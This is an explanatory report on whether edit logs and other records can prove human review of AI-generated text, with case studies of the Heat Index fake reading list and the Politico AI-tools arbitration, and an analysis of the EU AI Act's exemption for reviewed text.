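# Human review of AI-generated creative work, and whether edit logs can prove it

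## What counts as review, and what an edit log records

Human review of AI-generated creative work means that a person examines text or images produced by a generative model, then corrects, approves or rejects them before publication. Publishers and studios include it in their policies, unions ask for it, and some laws treat reviewed work differently. The European Union, for instance, waives a labelling duty for certain AI-generated text that a person has reviewed. Copyright offices consider the related question of whether a person contributed enough to count as the author.

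Most reviewers work alone, so an organisation that has to show a review took place usually relies on records. The most often cited is the edit log, which lists time-stamped changes to a file, such as insertions, deletions, pastes and saved versions. An edit log is good evidence of what happened to the file, but how strongly it supports a claim of review depends on what counts as review.

### Nominal and substantive review

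Review is nominal when someone holds the title of reviewer, or approves the output, without examining its substance. It is substantive when a competent person examines the content and has the time, information and authority to change or reject it. An editor who opens forty AI-written product descriptions, checks that none are blank and clicks "approve all" has done only a nominal review.

The distinction comes from an older debate about using computers to make or inform decisions about people in bail hearings, welfare offices and hiring. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green objects that any nominal human involvement satisfies the "solely" rules, which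 gives agencies a reason to add a person who rubber-stamps the output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a conceptual paper on human roles in AI systems, also argues that a person can be part of the decision process without providing meaningful oversight.

The seven stricter documents did not define "meaningful" precisely either. Green identified three elements they share: the reviewer has the competence and authority to override the machine, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

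Regulators have since become more exact. The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which the state's privacy agency enforces, contain a binding test of "human involvement" in automated decisions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision based on that analysis. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out a longer list in its draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The reviewer must be trained in the system's logic and limits, take the underlying data into account, and have real discretion to alter the outcome. The reviewer must also be involved in every decision while the outcome can still change, so occasional spot-checks do not suffice. The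 ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from November, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

None of these rules concerns novels or illustrations, but the conditions carry over without much strain.

Competence is the only requirement everybody names, but they disagree about how much a reviewer needs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, requires a reviewer who can do the whole task unaided and who keeps in practice by doing so. That is probably too strict for publishing, where copy editors routinely improve books they could not have written, but it seems about right for someone checking the doses in a medical leaflet.

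Access to sources corresponds to the "other information" in the Californian test. A reviewer who has only the model's text can judge its style and notice contradictions, but cannot tell whether a quotation is genuine.

Neither legal test mentions how much time the reviewer needs, so a publisher could hire a qualified editor, hand over the sources, grant a full veto and then allot ninety seconds per article. In the research literature, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires a review window longer than a competent reviewer would take, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

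A reviewer may also have authority in name only. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements that make overseers responsible for preventing harm but give them no means of doing it. A freelance proofreader whose objections the production desk can ignore is in roughly that position.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: causal power (the person can change the outcome), epistemic access (the person can know what is going on), self-control and "fitting intentions". Fitting intentions include a willingness to make the effort, which organisations cannot easily write into a job description. An expert with every resource may still do only a nominal review if they are bored.

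One person can also do both sorts of review in a single sitting. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a study of recruitment software, describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but studies the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time. Most of the employers in the study had believed that their process included meaningful human involvement. Similarly, an editor might read the opening of a long article closely, skim the rest, and then approve the whole.

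### Three questions for a record

People who ask for proof of human review may want to know whether a person reviewed the work, whether a person authored it, or whether the review caught what was wrong.

Whether a person reviewed the work depends on what they looked at, what they knew and what power they had to act. Authorship concerns where the expression came from. United States copyright law requires human authorship, meaning that protected expression must originate with a person. Whether the review caught the faults is a separate question, and answering it requires some independent knowledge of what the faults were.

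Whether a text was reviewed, who authored it and whether it is accurate are separate questions. An editor who checks every fact in an AI-written travel guide against timetables and maps, finds them all correct and publishes the text unchanged has done a substantive review but authored nothing. A writer who recasts every sentence of the same draft in a distinctive voice but keeps a wrong opening date for a museum has a fair claim to authorship of the new wording, even though the error remains. If the draft had no errors to begin with and was published without anyone reading it, the text would be accurate but unreviewed.

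The law firm Polsinelli, in the National Law Review's *Who Owns AI-Generated Content?* (2026), says that revising, selecting, arranging or transforming a model's output gives a person a stronger ownership claim. Verifying facts is valuable to readers, but it is not one of these activities, however diligently it is done.

The distinction between reviewing work and catching its faults is more contentious, because some scholars define effective oversight by its results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so they would call oversight that reduces neither ineffective, however well staffed it is. The two legal tests depend instead on the reviewer's position and conduct. It makes sense to treat reviewing and catching faults separately, because a reviewer can meet every condition in those tests and still miss faults.

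One cause of this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Green distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an editor lets a false sentence stand because the fact-checking tool did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence, as when an editor accepts a "corrected" surname although the source on the desk spells it differently. According to the research Green reviews, the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Experiments on people who review AI output, described later in this report, give a better idea of its size.

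Green goes further, arguing that even "meaningful" oversight does not improve outcomes. People given the power to override algorithms mostly use it badly, and explanations of how an algorithm works can increase their trust in its mistakes. Some of this pessimism may not apply to creative work, where an editor can look up facts such as dates. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where the reviewer has no answer to look up and the algorithm may well be the better forecaster. Green also cites a contrary case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Still, the argument is reason enough not to assume that a text is sound just because a qualified person had the time and authority to review it.

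### What each kind of record captures

Besides the edit log, organisations keep at least three other records of AI-assisted work.

| Record | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edit log | Time-stamped insertions, deletions, pastes and saved versions | Reading, checking, and decisions to leave a passage alone |
| Prompt log | The instructions and settings a person gave the model, and the outputs it returned | What anyone did with an output afterwards |
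| Approval record | Who approved which version, and when | What the approver examined before approving |
| Provenance metadata | Signed information, attached to the file, about how it came into being and changed | Work outside the software that writes the metadata, and the accuracy of the content |

An approval record is the weakest evidence that a person reviewed the work. In the ICO's recruitment case, it would show the same click for a candidate the manager had studied and for one the manager had barely glanced at. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks organisations to record how the human took part, which requires much more than a name and a time. An approval record does establish who accepted responsibility for a particular version.

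The edit log has a different weakness. It records changes, but much careful review ends without any. If one editor verifies every line of a sound draft and another just opens and closes it, both logs will show no edits, though the times may differ.

Edit logs and prompt logs are most useful for showing authorship, particularly in combination. The prompt log preserves what the model returned, and the edit log shows what happened to it next, so comparing them can separate a person's wording from the model's. Polsinelli's lawyers say that a prompt log may help show process but does not replace evidence of human-authored expression. Even the two logs together can mislead, because a person can generate text on another device and retype it, which leaves a plausible series of keystrokes in the edit log.

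Provenance metadata travels with the file, and its signature lets a recipient detect later tampering with the signed information. The signature cannot guarantee that the information was true or complete when someone signed it.

With all four, it matters whether the record is contemporaneous, meaning made during the work, or reconstructed afterwards. Polsinelli's lawyers advise companies to preserve drafts, edits and source files as they go, because an opponent in a copyright dispute may obtain version histories and prompt logs and use them to contest authorship, so the same file can help or hurt its owner.

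None of the four shows on its own whether the review caught the faults. An edit log can show that a reviewer replaced "1987" with "1978", but not which year is correct.

### Edit rate and the two reviewers

An edit log can be reduced to a single number, usually the edit rate, which is the number of word-level changes divided by the length of the text. In the example below, replacing one word with another counts as one change. Some methods would count it as two, a deletion and an insertion, which would double every figure here without changing the ranking.

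Suppose two reviewers receive the same 400-word AI-written text. Reviewer A spends twelve minutes checking five factual claims and corrects one word. Reviewer B spends forty seconds accepting 24 one-word style changes that the software suggested. A's edit rate is 1/400, or 0.25%. B's is 24/400, or 6%. By this measure B did 24 times as much as A, although only A checked whether the text was true.

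A little algebra shows why. Let the text have *n* words and *f* faults, each of which takes one word to fix. Let *c* be the share of faults the reviewer catches and *s* the number of other one-word changes. Then

edit rate = (*c* × *f* + *s*) / *n*

A publisher wants to know *c*, which the edit rate does not measure. B's 6% consists entirely of *s*. A's 0.25% could mean that A caught the draft's only fault, or that A caught one of four. The edit rate also falls as models improve, since a cleaner draft gives even an excellent reviewer less to correct.

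Green describes the same mistake in government. Several guidance documents say a decision should count as solely automated if officials agree with the algorithm too often, which makes frequent overrides look like proof of real oversight. Yet judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations for release, which inflated detention rates. Like an edit rate, a count of overrides measures activity.

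Other data, such as timing, would separate A from B. B averaged under two seconds per change and finished 400 words in forty seconds. Even if B spent all of that time reading and none deciding on changes, the pace would be 600 words a minute, about two and a half times that of an ordinary adult, so B almost certainly did not read the text properly. Timing is weaker evidence in A's favour, because A's edit log shows one replaced word and a long gap, and a coffee break would look the same. A record of the sources A opened would help, though it would miss a printed book or a phone call.

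A short note for each of the five claims, written at the time and giving the source and the result, would be better still. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. For A, this would show the work on claims that needed no correction. The edit log would also be more useful if it marked which changes a person typed and which a person accepted from a menu. This distinction matters for authorship too, since B's 24 new words came from software.

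All of this concerns whether A and B reviewed the text. Measuring how much they catch requires knowing what faults were there. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes seeding, or planting known faults in the material and measuring the share that a reviewer detects. A publisher could do this with test articles, or with articles meant for publication if it removed the planted faults first. One 400-word text holds too few faults for a reliable figure, so the result describes a reviewer's detection rate over many texts and does not certify any one of them.

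The same paper suggests comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Suppose independent checks find a factual error in one draft out of ten, and B has passed 200 drafts without a factual correction. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 200 were clean is less than one in a billion. Twenty factual corrections over the same 200 drafts would fit the measured error rate much better, but somebody would still have to check them, because B might have changed facts that were right.

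## Published work in which review was assumed, skipped or missed the fault

Reviewers A and B were both responsible for checking the text they were given, but nobody in the newsrooms of the *Chicago Sun-Times* or *The Philadelphia Inquirer* was responsible for checking the summer supplement both newspapers printed in May 2025. Ten of the fifteen books on its reading list did not exist. Six months later, an arbitrator found that Politico, an American political news company, had broken its union contract by publishing AI-generated text without human oversight. In both cases, public statements by the people involved show who handled the text and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading it.

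### The "Heat Index" supplement

"Heat Index" was a summer activities guide of about sixty pages, with advice on moonlight hikes, lemonade stands and hammocks. King Features, a Hearst company that supplies newspapers with comics and advice columns, sold it to the *Inquirer* and the *Sun-Times* as a ready-made insert. The *Inquirer* ran it on Thursday 15 May and the *Sun-Times* the following Sunday.

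The reading list named fifteen real authors. The invented titles included *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, credited to Andy Weir. According to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout*, the first real book was the eleventh entry, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*. CBS News reported that the last five titles were genuine, though the list's own descriptions dated two of them to the 1950s, which is odd in a guide to the summer of 2025.

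Other articles in the insert had similar faults. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, looked into a quotation from "Dr. Catherine Furst", described as a food anthropologist at Cornell University, and Cornell said no such person worked there. A piece on hammock culture cited a 2023 paper by a Colorado professor of leisure studies, but 404 Media's reporters could not find that author in the journal named.

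The writer, Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer in Chicago, was the first person who could have caught all this. He started on the insert in February for a March deadline without knowing which papers would run it, according to the Washington Post story reprinted as IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list*. He thought about checking Goodreads or calling local bookshops for recommendations, but asked a chatbot instead. He told reporters for 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that he usually checks such material but did not this time.

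Buscaglia seems to have been competent enough. He had once edited a weekly newspaper, and his day job involved editing and proofreading for AT&T. He had less time, since he freelanced late at night. He told Beres and Warzel that he had sometimes seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words, though he did not say that King Features paid so little. At that rate, a writer who spends an hour drafting a piece and another hour checking it earns $7.50 an hour instead of $15.

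Buscaglia said he had submitted a first draft to King Features, which apparently accepted it without substantive changes. King Features said that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. When Bauder (2025) covered the story for the Associated Press in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, it was still unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the draft. The company's chief executive later declined to comment. Someone may have read the draft without noticing the problem, or nobody may have read it. Either way, the ban on AI was a poor substitute for reading the draft, because an editor who looked up the titles would have found the problem without suspecting a chatbot.

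At the *Sun-Times*, the circulation department chose the insert and arranged for it to run, partly to save money. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, Victor Lim, a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said that nobody at the company had reviewed it. He said the company had never reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed that a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. Melissa Bell, the company's chief executive, later published a long apology. *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read a Fake ... Book List?* (Mariotti, 2025) quotes her explanation that the circulation staff had not shown the pages to any editor and had put them under a *Sun-Times* banner. Bell also counted her own quick approval of the deal among the mistakes.

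The *Inquirer* had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King Features for more than forty years. Its newsroom took no part in editing or producing the insert, according to the paper's report, *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The *Inquirer*'s editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a serious breach of internal policy. The *Sun-Times* had only a draft AI policy. The same pages ran in both papers, so the *Inquirer*'s finished policy made no difference here.

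Review by several people is less reliable than it looks if each relies on the others to check. Suppose a writer, a syndicate editor and a newspaper editor each miss 30% of the fake titles they check. If all three check and their misses are independent, 2.7% of fake titles get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If both editors leave the checking to the writer, 30% get through. If the writer doesn't check either, they all do.

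Commentators disagreed about who was most at fault. Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, does not really blame the newspapers' editors, because the insert came from a respected media company, and argues that King Features should have edited it thoroughly. Beres and Warzel point out that both papers put their own logos on the cover, which suggested that the content was theirs. Both points seem fair. A newspaper can reasonably leave the checking to a supplier, but it ought to find out what the supplier checks rather than assume, as the *Sun-Times* did by Lim's account.

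A brief check would have exposed the reading list. A reviewer who looked up three of the fifteen titles at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding all three genuine (5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13), and one who started at the top would not have found the first book. The rest of the supplement would have been harder to spot-check because much of it, such as the advice to fly a kite on a breezy afternoon, made no factual claims. A sensible reviewer would have listed the named people, titles and quotations and checked a sample of them.

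A reader who blogs about books as Tina TBR pointed out the fake titles on the Monday evening, four days after the *Inquirer* had printed them. According to the timeline in Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, the *Sun-Times* missed that post and responded only on Tuesday morning, after the list had spread on another social network. Its journalists then went through the section and reported further errors nine days later. Buscaglia had seemed to think only the reading list had problems.

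The *Sun-Times* changed its rules the most. *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Chicago Public Media promised to hold licensed editorial content to the same standards as its own and to tell readers where it came from. A spokesman later told Ragan that a new standards team would review such content with newsroom editors. That gives the job to named people with relevant skills, but the announced rule does not set how much time they will have for a sixty-page insert or which facts they must verify. Escobar said only that the *Inquirer* was looking at ways to improve its vetting. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia and restated its ban on AI, but its spokeswoman would not answer Ragan's written questions about the policy.

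### The Politico arbitration

The *Sun-Times* journalists' union complained that the insert had appeared without its members' knowledge, and worried about what this meant for the work they normally do. The union at Politico already had a contract that dealt with AI.

The PEN Guild, which represented more than 270 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. Its parent union, NewsGuild, described the AI terms in the press release *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract, as quoted in Semafor's *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, also required any use of AI in newsgathering to meet Politico's standards of journalistic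 ethics and "involve human oversight". That phrase does not specify who has to look at the output, how closely, or whether they must do so before publication.

One of the two products in dispute, Live Summaries, produced running coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and of the vice-presidential debate a few weeks later. Politico displayed the summaries near the top of its homepage. The arbitrator found that no human had edited them and that Politico had posted them outside its normal content system. The summaries contained factual errors, lacked context and broke house style rules.

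A Politico editor would probably have spotted some of the faults at a glance. Before the hearing, the union said in NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) that one summary used "criminal migrants", which the house stylebook bars. The debate summary repeated JD Vance's words about "illegal immigrants", another term that Politico's writers may not use, according to Techdirt's *Politico's Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked 'AI' Continues To Go Terribly*. The union also alleged misattributed political actions, which would have taken more work to catch because an editor would have had to know or look up who did what.

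The union also alleged that someone had quietly removed errors from the summaries, bypassing the newsroom's usual procedure for corrections. According to the union, the arbitrator found that Politico had not corrected the summaries. Both statements can be true if "corrected" means publishing a correction. Deleting a false sentence doesn't tell people who have already read it that it was wrong.

The other product, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the startup Capitol AI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its premium service. A subscriber named a policy subject and received a report of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to articles by Politico's journalists. No editor reviewed the reports. One treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. Futurism reported that when Ariel Wittenberg, the chair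 of the PEN Guild, asked about the impact of President Biden's oil policies, the answer listed only Trump's policies.

Staff also asked the tool what the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" were lobbying Congress about. Neither group exists, but the tool produced a plausible report. Few paying subscribers would ask such a question, so the example may make the tool look worse than it was in ordinary use. But a Politico Pro subscriber might well have asked the question about Biden's oil policies. Each test took minutes, and Politico could have run both before launch.

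Politico's management argued at the hearing in July 2025 that its AI experiments should not have to meet the editorial standards in the contract. Roush (2025) summarises that defence in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, drawing on Nieman Lab's report on the transcript. Politico had earlier told Semafor that customisable summaries were the feature its subscribers requested most and that the product was a "work in progress". The Daily Caller News Foundation repeated those comments.

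The argument would be stronger if Politico had only used the tools internally, because a newsroom has to try things that do not work yet, and it would make little sense to edit every test output to publication standard. But Politico put Live Summaries on its homepage during two of the biggest political events of the year and gave Report Builder to paying customers. Readers had no obvious reason to trust either product less than the rest of the site.

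It is harder to say what human oversight could mean for a tool like Report Builder. It generates text only when a subscriber asks for it, so an editor cannot read the text in advance. Politico could have held each report until someone had checked it, but that would have reduced the speed that presumably attracted subscribers. It could also have had journalists test the tool before launch, audit a sample of reports each week and block subjects on which it did badly. Occasional spot-checks would not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, but a union and a publisher can agree on a looser standard.

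The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to the union's summary, Politico had failed to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight for either product. The arbitrator wrote that AI wins if the goal is speed at the expense of accuracy and accountability, but that on those two measures the AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work. That wording limits the judgement to two products from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about what a newer model, or the same model with an editor, could do.

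These findings come from the winning side's account. Politico did not dispute them in its public response, a joint statement to staff by its chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) prints the statement in full. Sheikholeslami and Harris wrote that they respected the decision and would keep their commitments under the contract. They also said that technology companies were competing for Politico's readers, that the company had to adapt quickly, and that it would continue using AI to work more efficiently.

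After the arbitrator's ruling, the two sides still had to negotiate a remedy. In May 2026 the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that Politico had agreed to close Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. The case establishes that publishing with no review breached this contract. It gives other publishers little guidance on how much review would have been enough, because Politico never had to design oversight that would satisfy the contract.

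### Three kinds of failure, and what a log would have shown

The simplest failure is having no reviewer. This happened with both Politico products and in the "Heat Index" case, where the newspapers' editors never saw the pages.

A complete edit log of a Live Summary would show the software creating and publishing the text, with no human action in between. This is one of the few cases where a log is strong evidence about review, because nobody has time to read a text that goes live within seconds. But the log has to cover the system that was used to publish the summaries. Politico posted them outside its normal content system, whose revision history might have contained nothing about them, whether or not anyone had read them first.

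The later removals would appear in an edit log as deletions, possibly by a named member of staff, and somebody counting human edits might mistake them for review. The timestamps would show that the deletions came after publication. If the log kept the deleted wording, Politico could also use it to publish the missing corrections. For Report Builder, a prompt log of every request and report would be more useful, because the company could use it to find and notify the subscribers who had received false information.

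In the next kind of failure, someone handles the text and can stop it but isn't responsible for checking it. The *Sun-Times* circulation department selected, packaged and sent out the insert. Its staff could presumably have rejected it, but their job was to sell and deliver newspapers, and they trusted King Features to have edited it.

Records of that work could look reassuring. An edit log might show that a person opened the file and added the *Sun-Times* banner, and an approval record might show a name, a date and the final version. Neither would show that the person had approved the insert for distribution and left its accuracy to somebody else. An approval form with a field for what the approver had examined would have helped. If the approver had entered "layout and page count", an editor would have known that someone still needed to check the facts.

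The log at King Features would be harder to interpret. If the company did accept the first draft without substantive changes, its edit log would be nearly empty, but a careful review of a sound draft would also leave a nearly empty log. This draft was faulty, so such a log would mean that nobody checked the titles or that somebody checked them very badly, but anyone reading it before publication would not have known about the faults.

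Buscaglia's files might have been the most informative. His prompt log would have contained the request for book recommendations and the chatbot's answer, and an edit log of his draft might have shown that he pasted in the whole list at once. With those logs, King Features would have known that he had broken its policy. But a company that forbids AI has no obvious reason to ask its freelancers for prompt logs, which anyone who ignored the ban would have strong reason to withhold.

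In the remaining kind of failure, a reviewer checks the work but misses the fault. This is hard to identify from outside, because the printed error looks the same whether someone checked badly or nobody checked.

One quotation in "Heat Index" may be an example. The insert quoted Mark Ellison on hammocks and described him as a resource management coordinator for Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Beres and Warzel found a real Mark Ellison who works in that region and runs a company called Pinnacle Forest Therapy. He once wrote about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, but he has never worked for the park service and had never communicated with Buscaglia. Buscaglia was surprised when they told him this, and said he usually checks the source and thought he had done so here.

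He may have misremembered, or he may have done a quick search that turned up the right name, the right mountains and an article about hammocks. A search like that is enough to catch "Dr. Catherine Furst", who seems not to exist, but it tends to confirm Ellison because so much of the description is true. Catching the error would have meant finding the original quotation or contacting Ellison.

A book review in *The New York Times* may be another example. Poynter reported that union leaders at the paper complained to management about the review, whose language resembled that of a review in *The Guardian*, and blamed inadequate AI policies. Newspaper book reviews normally go through an editor. If this one did, the editor could have read it carefully and still had no reason to compare it with another paper's review.

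Reviewers also miss errors in work written without AI. Bell's roughly 2,430-word apology for the supplement needed a correction because it misstated which comics the *Sun-Times* buys from King Features. More than one person probably read the apology before publication.

When a reviewer checks a text but misses an error, the edit log may still show plenty of time spent and corrections made elsewhere. The log would give a publisher good reason to believe a review took place, and might make the text look safer than it is. Browser history would show whether Buscaglia searched for Ellison, but not what he concluded from the results. A short note made at the time would be more useful. If it had read "Ellison: real, wrote about hammocks for the state tourism board", a second reader could have seen that the source supported neither the job title nor the quotation.

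## The European rule that exempts reviewed text from AI labels

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter published text on matters of public interest must tell readers. Publishers are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Politico's union contract required human oversight without defining it, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has explained what it accepts as review under this rule.

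The rule applies to text published on or after 2 August 2026, even if it was generated earlier. Many publishers presumably want to avoid a label, so the exemption gives them a reason to pay for human review, but also to claim reviews that never took place.

### Which work needs a label

The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a media company as the deployer when its staff use AI, or when freelancers do so on its behalf and under its control. A company that only distributes AI-generated content made by others is not a deployer.

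This could leave a gap for syndicated material. Suppose a European newspaper bought a supplement like "Heat Index" from a supplier that had banned AI. The only deployer might be the freelancer who ignored the ban, and the newspaper would then have no duty to label the supplement.

Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. For the labeling rule to apply, the text must also aim to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety, and scientific or cultural developments that may be publicly debated. Its examples of covered text include an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle article with AI-altered passages comparing the effects of diets on a disease, and a meteorological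 institute's AI-generated storm warning.

The rule does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels. It covers advertisements and product descriptions only if they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. It also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, so it probably would not cover a tool like Politico's Report Builder.

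A publisher could therefore issue an AI-written fantasy novel that nobody had read without a visible label, although the company that provides the AI system must separately add a machine-readable mark to its output. Non-fiction can need a label, and the Commission gives a self-published book on climate change as one example. A novel about a real and current political scandal would be harder to classify, because it might aim to inform as well as entertain.

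Images, audio and video come under another part of Article 50(4), which deals with deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic picture of an invented person can qualify because such a person could plausibly exist, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

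Deployers must disclose deepfakes, but the duty is lighter for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, where the disclosure must not hamper their display or enjoyment. A film with a digitally de-aged actor could carry the notice in its opening credits, and a gallery could print it on an exhibition leaflet or entrance ticket. If a work is both creative and informative, the Commission applies the ordinary labelling rules.

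Human review does not remove the duty to disclose a deepfake. A film editor who has examined every frame of a de-aged actor must still tell the audience that AI was used, though a newspaper editor who has properly checked an AI-written article need not tell readers. The difference makes some sense, because an editor can remove a false statement from an article, but checking a convincing deepfake does not make it look less authentic.

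### What the Commission accepts as review

The guidelines define human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. The alternative is editorial control, in which a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, exercises real authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of the text. It must base these decisions on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of the information and the trustworthiness of the sources.

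This comes close to substantive review as defined at the start of this report, though the Commission does not mention time. Its definition of human review also omits the authority to reject a text, which it lists only under editorial control. Read literally, the definition could cover a thorough check by an expert whose objections the publisher is free to ignore.

The European Commission is clearer about what does not count:

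- spelling and grammar checks, or other purely formal ones
- the mere existence of an editorial policy
- automated review
- quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance

One of its examples combines several of these. An AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles, then a human editor makes a superficial grammar check before publication. The publisher must label those articles. AI-generated articles about EU policy that a website posts without deliberate review also need labels. The self-published climate book needs a label because no competent person has reviewed it on behalf of either the author or the platform that sells it.

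The Commission considers an AI-altered newspaper article exempt from labelling if the editor-in-chief has controlled it. An academic blog is exempt after internal peer review if the research centre that manages it takes editorial responsibility. A listed company's AI-generated sustainability report is exempt if professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have reviewed it. An AI-assisted translation of a human-written article can also be exempt, but only if a person has reviewed the translation itself.

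Some of these examples are less demanding than the definition. The Commission accepts AI-generated public safety warnings "approved by a public official", which could mean a careful check or a single click. The definition would require the official to verify the substance, perhaps with only minutes before a flood. Similarly, a compliance officer might know the reporting rules very well but be unable to tell whether the emissions figures are right.

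The guidelines also don't specify how much fact-checking is enough. Suppose an editor reads an AI-written article closely and verifies two of its nine factual claims. That is more than a cursory approval, but a regulator could reasonably object that the editor didn't check the other seven. It would probably matter whether the two were the claims most likely to be wrong or to cause harm.

Because the exemption depends on the review process, readers cannot conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the text or that its facts are correct.

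The other condition is editorial responsibility. In the guidelines, this means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it. The European Commission wants the holder's identity and contact details to be easy to find, for instance in a website's terms and conditions or a book's edition notice.

### AI changes after sign-off

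A publisher that has properly reviewed a text still loses the exemption if it then uses AI to make substantive changes. The European Commission treats a text that AI modifies, supplements or reformulates after editorial sign-off as AI-generated or manipulated.

Suppose an editor checks and approves an article about a vaccine, and the publishing system then uses AI to make a shorter version for the newspaper's app. The article says that the vaccine halved hospital admissions among adults over 65, but the short version drops the age group. The editor's check did not cover the short version, so the newspaper would have to label it or, presumably, have someone review it before publication.

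The Commission does not define "substantive" here. An AI spell-checker that corrects "recieve" is surely harmless. Rewriting a headline seems substantive even if it changes only six words, since many people read only the headline. To be safe, a publisher could finish all AI editing before the final human approval.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, which was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 as L 2024/1689. The guidelines' formal status is also a little unclear. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until all the language versions were available. They were to apply only once adopted.

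The European Commission's web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted. The page, last updated on 5 November, lists 23 language versions, one fewer than the EU's 24 official languages, but gives no separate date for formal adoption and no Official Journal reference. Whatever the guidelines' status, publishers have had to follow Article 50(4) since August.

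### The shrinking duty to keep records

A publisher that relies on the exemption may have to show that it qualifies. The main guide to doing so is a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in a process run by the Commission. Over three versions, they reduced the records that a publisher had to keep.

| Requirement for using the exemption | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | June 2026 final code |
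|---|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overview of review measures and staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation demonstrating that texts underwent review | Yes | Yes | No, a policy is enough |
| Date of review and approval | Yes | No | No |
| Reference to the approved version | Yes | No | No |

Under the first draft, each text would have had a basic approval record with a file name, web address or other identifier for the approved version. The law firm Cooley noted in *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026) that the March version had dropped these items.

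The March version, the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), still required "minimal documentation" that the texts had undergone review or control, but did not specify what would demonstrate this for a particular article. The experts who chaired the drafting groups said in their introduction that they had made elements voluntary where these went beyond the Act's obligations. They gave this as a general reason and did not mention the date or the version reference.

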